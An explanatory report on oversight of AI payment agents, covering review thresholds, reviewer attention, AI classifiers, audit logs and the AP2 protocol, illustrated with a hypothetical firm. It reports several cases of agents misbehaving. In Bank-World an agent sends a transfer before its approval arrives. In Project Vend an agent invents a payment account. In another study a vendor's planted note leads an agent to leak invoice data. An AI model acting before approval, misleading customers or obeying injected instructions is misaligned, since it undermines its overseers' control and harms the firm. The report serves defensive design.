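Testing an agent by asking what it would do can also give false reassurance. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how often ten models asked permission when judging a proposed action and when carrying out the same task with tools. All ten asked less often when carrying out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the second setting also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. The second setting is arguably closer to ordinary use, where nobody reminds the agent that it could ask.

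Raising the stakes reduced the rate of acting without asking by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model, and making the action irreversible reduced it by 17 to 63 points. Many of the paired scenarios also differed in some other way, so these figures are rough. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, they made the right choice 97% to 100% of the time. Sikaroudi's prompted rule was less reliable under pressure.

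An agent may also request approval and then act before receiving it. In a simulated bank in *Bank-World* (2026), a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, which used a Gemini model, then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It requested approval for the larger sum but sent the money while the request was pending. The manager approved the new amount three minutes later, so an audit that checked only amounts would find nothing wrong. Software that accepts only the exact payment a person has approved, as in the ChainIT design, would have blocked the transfer.

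For now, it is useful to add a review when an agent has doubts, but the agent's confidence is a poor reason to skip one. If Acme's rules send a payment to Jane for review, she should review it even if the agent is confident.

### What a clean record proves

If Acme's agent makes no mistakes for months, the firm will want to review less. How much less depends on the strength of the evidence. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of N independent payments without an error is (1 − ε)^N. For 1,000 payments, that chance falls to 5% when ε is about 0.3%. After 1,000 payments without an error, Acme can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 ÷ N. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same calculation to a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence,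 ten clean approvals are consistent with an error rate as high as 25.9%.

If the error rate p is 0.3% instead of 1%, an agent that makes 4,000 payments a year would still get about 12 wrong. Even so, a $15 review that catches half of the errors would be worthwhile only for payments above $10,000, so a thousand clean payments would seem to justify raising the threshold from $3,000 to $10,000.

The calculation also assumes that "clean" describes the agent's work before Jane corrects it. Suppose the agent proposed 20 wrong payments out of 1,000 and Jane corrected them all. Acme's accounts would show no errors, but the agent's error rate would be 2%. For this reason, *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that decisions about autonomy should be based on uncorrected results.

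Unnoticed errors are harder to deal with. If the only evidence is that Jane rejected nothing in 1,000 reviews, the 0.3% bound applies to p × d, the share of payments in which she catches an error. If she catches only 15% of errors, as many as 2% of the agent's payments could be wrong. Her reviews would save at most 0.3 cents per dollar, so it would not be worth showing her payments below $5,000, even though the agent might be wasting a lot of money. Before raising the threshold, Acme should check a sample of old payments thoroughly enough to find the errors Jane would miss.

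### Larger payments, new models and patient adversaries

A record of small payments is weak evidence about large ones. If 990 of Acme's 1,000 clean payments were below $500 and only 10 were above $4,000, the bound for the large payments is 25.9%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. Larger invoices may be more complicated, and they are more attractive to fraudsters. Acme would need a separate record for each size of payment, and probably for new and established vendors too. *Scan the Skill* also warns that a 95% bound applies to one record at a time. With 20 separate records, there is a good chance that at least one bound is too low.

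Caution also limits the evidence about an agent's reliability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a user who delegates only where error is provably low learns little about other tasks. Acme can avoid this by letting the agent propose larger payments while Jane continues to review all of them. The proposals she approves without correction would build a record before any larger payment went out unreviewed.

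An agent's past record is weaker evidence about a new model version. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports a credit experiment in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the line between approval and denial. Han argues that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model or the arrangement of agents around it changes materially. Frequent updates can make this demanding. A firm that makes 300 payments a month and changes models every two months never has more than 600 payments as evidence about the current version, so its bound never falls below 0.5%. Running the new version on old invoices would give some evidence sooner, but only about problems those invoices contained.

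An adversary can also build a clean record deliberately. A dishonest vendor might send honest $400 invoices for a year and then a false one for $9,000, once the agent can pay that much without review. Honest invoices don't reveal the plan, so no number of them gives a statistical bound on this risk. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) therefore proposes that an agent earn authority only below a fixed ceiling. The system's guarantee depends on the most authority the agent could ever earn, not on how much it has today. Letting unused authority expire does not change this, because the agent can earn it back through the same good behaviour.

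Acme could follow this approach by moving its threshold between $3,000 and $10,000 according to the record, and planning for losses as if the threshold were always $10,000. If the monthly cap stayed at $25,000, a patient fraudster could get larger single payments through but could not take more in total.

### European card payments

The European Union has tied a payment threshold to a measured record since 2019. Its rules normally require two forms of proof that a customer is making an online payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider can skip this step for a payment that its real-time analysis considers low-risk, if the provider's overall fraud rate is low enough. The limits for online card payments are:

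| Largest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Average fraud per payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column multiplies the first two. At €500, a fraud rate of 0.026% would have kept the average fraud per payment at €0.13, but regulators set a stricter limit. They allow no exemption of this kind above €500, however good the provider's record is. A provider whose fraud rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption.

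These tiers still applied in November 2026, although the wider payment rules were close to being replaced. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but nothing had yet become law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The new package would repeal the 2015 directive on which the tiers are based (Council of the EU, 2026).

The scheme avoids some of the weaknesses of a record like Acme's. Customers who see a charge they did not make have a strong reason to report it, so the fraud rate does not depend on the provider's own reviewers. Providers also have far more data. Acme would need about 30,000 clean payments to rule out an error rate above 0.01%, which could take many years, whereas a large card issuer might process that many in an hour. But one badly configured agent among thousands of good ones can leave the pooled rate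 almost unchanged, so an issuer that set thresholds for agents this way would still need to check each customer's results.

### How users extend autonomy in practice

Users of AI agents seldom do these calculations. The best evidence of what they do instead is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other software that uses the company's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

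Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones. Others may have got tired of the prompts. *Scan the Skill* cites a published roadmap in which OpenClaw acknowledges that users turn on unattended mode once requests arrive faster than they can read them.

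Monitoring and interrupting also work better for code than for payments. A programmer can stop the agent halfway, run tests and undo a bad change. Acme can't interrupt a bank transfer that has already gone through, and may take weeks to find out that an invoice was false. Anthropic says that checking an agent's work in finance may require significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

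In the study's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading was among the most independent uses, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude Code also contributed to its own supervision, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic trains its models to do this by putting them in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. The study could not establish whether Claude Code paused at the right moments.

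### The London Whale

Claude Code's users loosened their controls after gaining experience, but in 2012 the bank JPMorgan loosened its limits on a trading desk because the desk kept exceeding them. The desk, part of the bank's Chief Investment Office, held so many credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) that other traders called the London trader responsible "the Whale". The bank went on to lose about $6.2 billion on these contracts.

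A US Senate subcommittee investigation published in 2013 found that the office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, then adopted a new model that ended the breach by cutting the office's estimated risk from $132 million to $66 million. The positions were no safer, and the office roughly tripled them in the first quarter. The bank's own inquiry later found that the new model contained spreadsheet errors.

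Acme could make the same mistake without changing its threshold. If the firm estimates p with software and switches to a version that gives lower figures, more payments will go through without review, just as if someone had raised the threshold. The person who approves changes to the threshold should therefore also approve changes to how p is estimated, and should not be the person whose invoices are waiting.

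Pressure to raise a review threshold can still be reasonable. If invoices pile up on Jane's desk and suppliers start charging for late payment, each review costs more. If that cost rises from $15 to $30, the threshold rises from $3,000 to $6,000. But a queue of invoices is no evidence that the agent makes fewer errors, and it doesn't change how large a loss Acme could survive, so it gives Acme no reason to raise a hard limit.

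## How often reviewers catch a bad payment

Acme based its review thresholds on a guess that Jane catches half of the wrong payments she sees, but she might catch far fewer. The payment software records only that she clicked "approve", not whether she called the vendor first or only glanced at the total.

Anyone with the authority to approve a payment can do so. To review it, they also need information that could expose an error, time to use that information and some reason to look. Suppose a cloud vendor's bank account changed yesterday, but Jane's screen shows only the vendor's name and $6,200. She can approve the payment but can't review it, because the request looks the same as last month's. Her approval still identifies who accepted responsibility, but it doesn't reduce the loss if the new account is wrong.

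### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send an interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also repaid the whole loan, sending about $900 million in all. As the bank's procedure required, one person had entered the payment, a second had checked it and a third had approved it.

According to the federal trial court's findings, staff had to enter an internal account in three fields of the loan software to keep the principal inside the bank. They filled in only one, and all three people missed the error because they believed that one was enough. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

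If three reviewers each miss half of all errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss one error in eight. But if they share a misunderstanding, they will all miss every error it causes. Citibank's procedure added reviewers without adding another way to find out what the software would do.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep the money, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022. Citibank had settled with the ten remaining lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

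### One bad request in 200

Suppose Jane receives 200 payment requests a day and one of them is bad. If she does nothing else for eight hours, she has 2.4 minutes for each. Comparing an invoice with the order and phoning the vendor might take ten minutes, so doing that for every request would take more than 33 hours. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.5% of the time but will let through 250 bad payments over 250 working days, and she may not hear about the mistakes for weeks.

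People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

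People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Searchers also require more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this higher threshold as the main cause of the extra misses.

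Demanding more evidence is partly sensible, as a simple model from signal detection theory shows. Suppose Jane rates how suspicious each request seems. Sound requests average 0 on her scale and bad ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She queries any request she rates above a chosen level.

| Jane queries requests above | Bad requests caught | Sound requests queried per day |
|---|---|---|
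| 1 | 84% | 32 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.3 |

Jane is equally good at telling bad requests from sound ones in every row. At level 1, she holds up 32 legitimate payments a day. Colleagues and vendors will complain about many of these delays, but fraudsters won't complain when she approves their invoices. This feedback pushes her towards level 3, where she misses five out of six bad requests.

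The laboratory tasks mostly involve finding letters or weapons in pictures. Reading an invoice is a different kind of task, so the effect may differ in size, but the pressure on Jane's threshold does not depend on the task involving pictures.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, so they provide plenty of evidence about people approving things out of habit. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer in Jane's position would approve 99.5%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more revealing. People probably have opinions about a plan, while a single command in the middle of a task is mainly an interruption.

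Anthropic tested reviewers' attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

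Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session.

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Having the testers review every command the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

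Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The article gives no false-alarm rate from the trial, which makes the 89% hard to judge, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Simon Willison, an independent developer, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

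Jane might do better than the testers, because she answers for Acme's money and reviewing payments is part of her job. The testers were not working on their own projects, and the prompts interrupted them. A finance director can also understand an amount and a payee more easily than many programmers can interpret a long command. But a competent false invoice looks like a real one, so it may be harder to spot than the planted command, which was clearly dangerous.

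The trial therefore can't supply a detection rate for payments, but it makes 50% look like something Acme should measure before relying on it.

### A $444 billion order at Citigroup

A person can miss an error even when the screen shows it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Each index unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

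The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once without scrolling. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion because each order exceeded either $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final screen showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

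Automatic checks rejected another $7 billion of orders before trading began and suspended $163 billion more after it began. Citigroup's software was also spreading the orders over the day, and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10. The trader, who had noticed an unexpected position in another system, then cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. A desk covering for absent colleagues had failed to escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders, and a separate monitoring team sent its email about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

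No person stopped any part of the order until the selling had begun. Software had already blocked $255 billion of it, but only by checking individual orders. Like Knight Capital, Citigroup had nothing that enforced a limit on the total. Its New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident.

*The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the pop-up's design may also have trained traders to override warnings. A firm that sends Jane an alert about every slightly unusual invoice risks the same result.

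### Whether another AI can review

Software doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, so Acme might have a second AI model do some of Jane's reviews. But whatever led the first model to propose a bad payment may also lead the second to approve it. Anthropic ran into this problem in an office shop.

In the first phase of the experiment, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

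In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, and the shop stopped losing money in most weeks.

The manager probably deserves little of the credit. It approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic does not report how many refunds and discounts there were, so the net effect on revenue is unclear.

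Anthropic changed much else during the same phase:

- Newer models replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and employees grew tired of haggling.

The experiment can't isolate the manager's effect because it didn't include a shop with the new models and tools but no manager. The cost display and price research directly address sales at a loss. Anthropic counts the mandatory procedures among its most effective changes and concludes that the shop may have become profitable "in spite of the CEO".

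Claudius and its manager ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A second copy of the same model is unlikely to raise something that the first has not considered.

An AI check may be more useful for deciding which requests Jane should read closely. Suppose it catches 89% of bad payments, as Anthropic's classifier did with commands, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It would flag about 11 of the 200 daily requests, and about 8% of those would be bad, compared with 0.5% of the original queue. Jane would have more than 40 minutes for each. If she caught 80% of the bad payments among them, she and the check together would catch 71% of all bad payments.

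The other 11% of bad payments, more than two dozen a year, would never reach Jane, and one of them could ruin Acme. Acme should therefore send her every payment large enough to threaten the firm, whether or not the AI check flags it.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Jane would make an error of commission by approving a false invoice because the agent recommended paying it. She would make an error of omission by missing a changed bank account because no alert appeared.

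In flight simulations run by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models may strengthen this effect because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

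In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight required. In his view, the requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and lets the agencies and vendors responsible for the system avoid blame. He proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

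The same thing could happen at Acme. Its directors let the agent prepare payments of up to $100,000 only because Jane and a second approver must agree to them. If the two miss most errors, Acme may be worse off than it would be with a hard limit of $5,000 and no reviewers.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in one study relied mainly on human evaluation.

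Green's argument is weaker for payments than for the decisions he had in mind, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can look up whether a released defendant will commit a crime, but Acme can check whether it placed an order and whether a bank account belongs to the vendor. So a payment reviewer can meet Green's demand for evidence if the firm gives her those facts and measures how often she catches errors.

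### Sending fewer requests, and explaining them better

One reply to the critics is to send reviewers fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that escalates five actions a day may be safer than one that escalates five hundred, because the reviewer will read all five. The study supports this with a model of reviewer fatigue and did not test people.

Yan (2026) tested people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with less encouraging results. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, some of which spent money, and 7 of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information,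 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not explain the lower blocking rate. Still, the result gives Acme little reason to expect Jane to read more carefully just because she has fewer requests.

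Which requests reach the reviewer also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 200 requests a day, that would be 78 reviews for the first system and 59 for the second.

More direct evidence supports giving reviewers better explanations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

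*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval screen. In one example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A malicious note from a vendor leads it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

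The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, assigned 20 to each screen, and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. Some of the tasks involved procurement.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
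| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the consequence statement over the log was uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that included zero. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log.

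At these speeds, Jane would need about 54 minutes to review 200 short descriptions and 1 hour 51 minutes to review 200 consequence statements. The extra hour could be well worth it. But half of the requests the volunteers judged were malicious, so they had good reason to be suspicious. If only one request in 200 were bad, Jane would probably catch a smaller share of the bad ones than the volunteers did, on any of the four screens.

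### Planted errors

Acme could also make bad requests less rare by planting some. Many countries require something similar at airports, where a system projects images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed 50 test images containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the tests, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms did not rise noticeably. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the tests. Planting invoices with inflated prices might therefore do little to help Jane notice a changed bank account.

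Other studies had less favourable results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a series of experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test images did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

Planted errors measure Jane's attention, so they would be worth using even if they didn't improve it. Suppose Acme adds ten false requests a day, which its software discards if she approves them. After 20 working days, it has 200 results. If she caught 120, Acme can be 95% confident that her detection rate for errors of that kind is between about 53% and 67%. Acme could then base its review threshold on this estimate instead of the guess it uses now, although the estimate wouldn't cover kinds of fraud that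 nobody at Acme thought to plant.

### Independent checks and delays

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If Jane and a colleague each catch half of the bad payments independently, they catch 75% between them. If the colleague approves whatever Jane has approved, the pair still catches only 50%. According to Becker and colleagues, some experiments on paired searchers found that a second person reduces the low-prevalence effect, while others found no benefit.

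Acme can make the checks more independent by giving the two people different evidence. Jane might compare the invoice with the order while her colleague phones the vendor on a number Acme already had on file. The colleague should also decide before seeing Jane's answer or the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to commit to a decision before seeing its advice.

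Making Jane wait before she can click "approve" would probably achieve little. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to pause before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Holding the money after she approves is more promising, because it gives other people time to notice a mistake. Citigroup's trading software happened to create such a delay in 2022 because it spread orders over the day. When the trader cancelled the mistaken order, less than 1% of the $189 billion that entered the program had been sold.

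Holding a payment prevents a loss only if someone finds the problem before the money is sent. Citibank discovered the Revlon error the day after the payment. An overnight hold would have prevented the loss only if staff had run the same checks on pending payments. During a hold, Acme could notify the employee who ordered the service and, if the vendor's bank account has changed, send the vendor a notice at its old contact details.

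The hold doesn't have to make payments late if the agent prepares them a day early. Urgent invoices are harder, because if Jane can waive the hold whenever a vendor says it needs the money today, a fraudster will say that too.

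## Transaction records that prove what was authorised

Some bad payments will get past Jane, and Acme will then have to find out what happened. For that it needs a transaction record, a log of who authorised what, and what the software then paid and when. An insurer that asks whether the agent stayed within its authority in January won't accept Jane's memory as proof. The record doesn't stop any payment, and it helps only if it is complete, outsiders can trust it and someone reads it.

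### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose an auditor arrives in June to examine a $4,900 payment that Acme's agent made in January.

| Part of the record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay approved cloud invoices when due | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its task |
| Limits in force | $5,000 per payment, version 7 of the policy | The auditor may apply June's limits to January's payment |
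| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent, running the model's January release | The auditor may test a model that behaves differently |
| Data seen | The invoice as it arrived, and the vendor's bank details at 10:02 | A false invoice is hard to tell from one the agent misread |
| Approval | None needed below $5,000 | A permitted payment looks the same as one that skipped review |
| Execution | $4,900 sent at 10:04 to the account on file | The payment may differ from the one Acme authorised |
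| Result | Bank confirmation, and proof that the service was running | A failed, refunded or worthless purchase looks complete |

The approval and the execution need to refer to the same details. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two people can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file later sent to the bank. Their design also stores each outside fact separately, with its source, its retrieval time and what it does not prove. For example, a company register may confirm that a vendor exists without showing that the bank account on the invoice belongs to that vendor.

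If Acme stores less and reruns the agent when someone asks a question, a newer model may make a different decision from the one that acted. Han compared four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, which came out over 185 days, on 32 constructed financial cases. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 cases, but they differed from it in different cases. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The newer models may have been right, but their answers don't show what an older model did with Acme's money.

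Recording the model's version helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. Providers withdraw old versions, and Anthropic no longer accepts the setting that reduces randomness on a newer Opus model. Even a Claude Haiku model with a fixed release date and that setting at zero gave a different answer in 1 of 320 runs. The result also depends on how the agents are arranged. When Han gave the same 32 cases to a single agent and a team of ten, all using the same small model, they reached the same decision in only 16. The record should therefore include what each agent passed to the next. Whether an agent's written reasoning truthfully explains its decision is a separate problem.

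### How a hash chain exposes a change

A detailed record is of little use in a dispute if Acme could have rewritten it. Software can use hashes to make changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always gives the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

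A toy version calculates each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash (zero for the first entry) by 31, adding the payment in dollars, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose someone later changes the second payment from $4,900 to $9,400.

| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,800 | 809 | 809 |
| 2 | $4,900 | 69 | 581 |
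| 3 | $1,200 | 348 | 268 |

The third payment is still $1,200, but its hash has changed because it depends on the second. Undetected changes are easy to make in the toy version, since changing $4,900 to $5,897 gives the same hash, 69. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs. Nobody has published two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. To expose this, Acme can regularly send the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor holds 348 and the log now has 268 for the same entry, someone has altered the log. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection, so sending one each night leaves up to a day's payments unprotected.

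A digital signature links an entry to a particular key. Jane's device keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. To sign a payment, the device hashes the details and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. In the ChainIT design, the hash covers the source account, payee, destination, amount, currency, fees and period of validity, among other details. If someone changes even one digit of the destination account, the signature fails the check.

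Neither the chain nor a signature shows whether an entry is true. If a vendor bills Acme for a service it never delivered, the chain preserves the false invoice. A signature proves that someone used Jane's key, but she may not have read the invoice, or a thief may have had her unlocked phone. The chain also can't reveal a payment that never entered the log. To find these problems, Acme has to compare the log with other evidence, such as the bank's statement or confirmation from the engineers who were supposed to use the service.

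### A purchase with the account holder present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and payment companies proof of what an agent may buy. This proof comes from mandates, which are digitally signed statements of the purchases or payments the account holder allows the agent to make. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

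The launch version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate: an intent mandate for the request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate for the charge. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Each is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it covers a specific purchase. An open checkout mandate roughly replaces the intent mandate, and a closed one roughly replaces the cart mandate.

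Suppose Jane wants a label printer for less than $300 and stays at her desk while the agent shops. In the launch version's terms, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent records Jane's request as an intent mandate.
2. The agent puts a $279 printer in a basket. The merchant signs the basket, which, as PayPal explains, guarantees that it will fulfil the order.
3. A trusted screen shows Jane the basket and the card. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs the cart and payment mandates.
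4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the card details. That company checks the mandate and returns a token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the cart mandate. The merchant checks the basket, its payment processor checks the payment, and both issue signed receipts.

Under the current rules, no language model may run the trusted screen. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent that controlled the screen could show Jane one basket and have her sign for another. The mandates for the basket and the payment both contain the hash of the merchant's signed basket. If the merchant swapped the printer for another, or the agent used the payment for another order, the hashes would not match.

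### The same purchase while Jane is away

If Jane wants the agent to wait for a lower price, she signs the conditions before she leaves. She might allow it to buy one label printer, from either of two merchants, for less than $250. *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide from the payments company Worldline, gives a similar example of a consumer who wants new trainers as soon as they go on sale, provided they cost less than €250.

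AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a mandate can contain, including acceptable products and quantities, merchants, payment methods, a price range, a total budget and dates. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so another agent that obtained a copy could not use it. When the price falls, the agent signs the final basket and payment with its own key and sends them with Jane's signed conditions. The merchant and the card company then check the purchase against those conditions. If the merchant can't tell whether the purchase meets them, it can require Jane to come back and confirm.

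AP2 is weak against duplicate purchases. The specification forbids an agent to present another open mandate before it receives a rejection, but a faulty agent might present the same mandate to two merchants. Each merchant would see a valid order for one printer. Only someone who sees both payments, such as the card issuer, could catch the duplicate, so AP2 doesn't replace the issuer's own running total.

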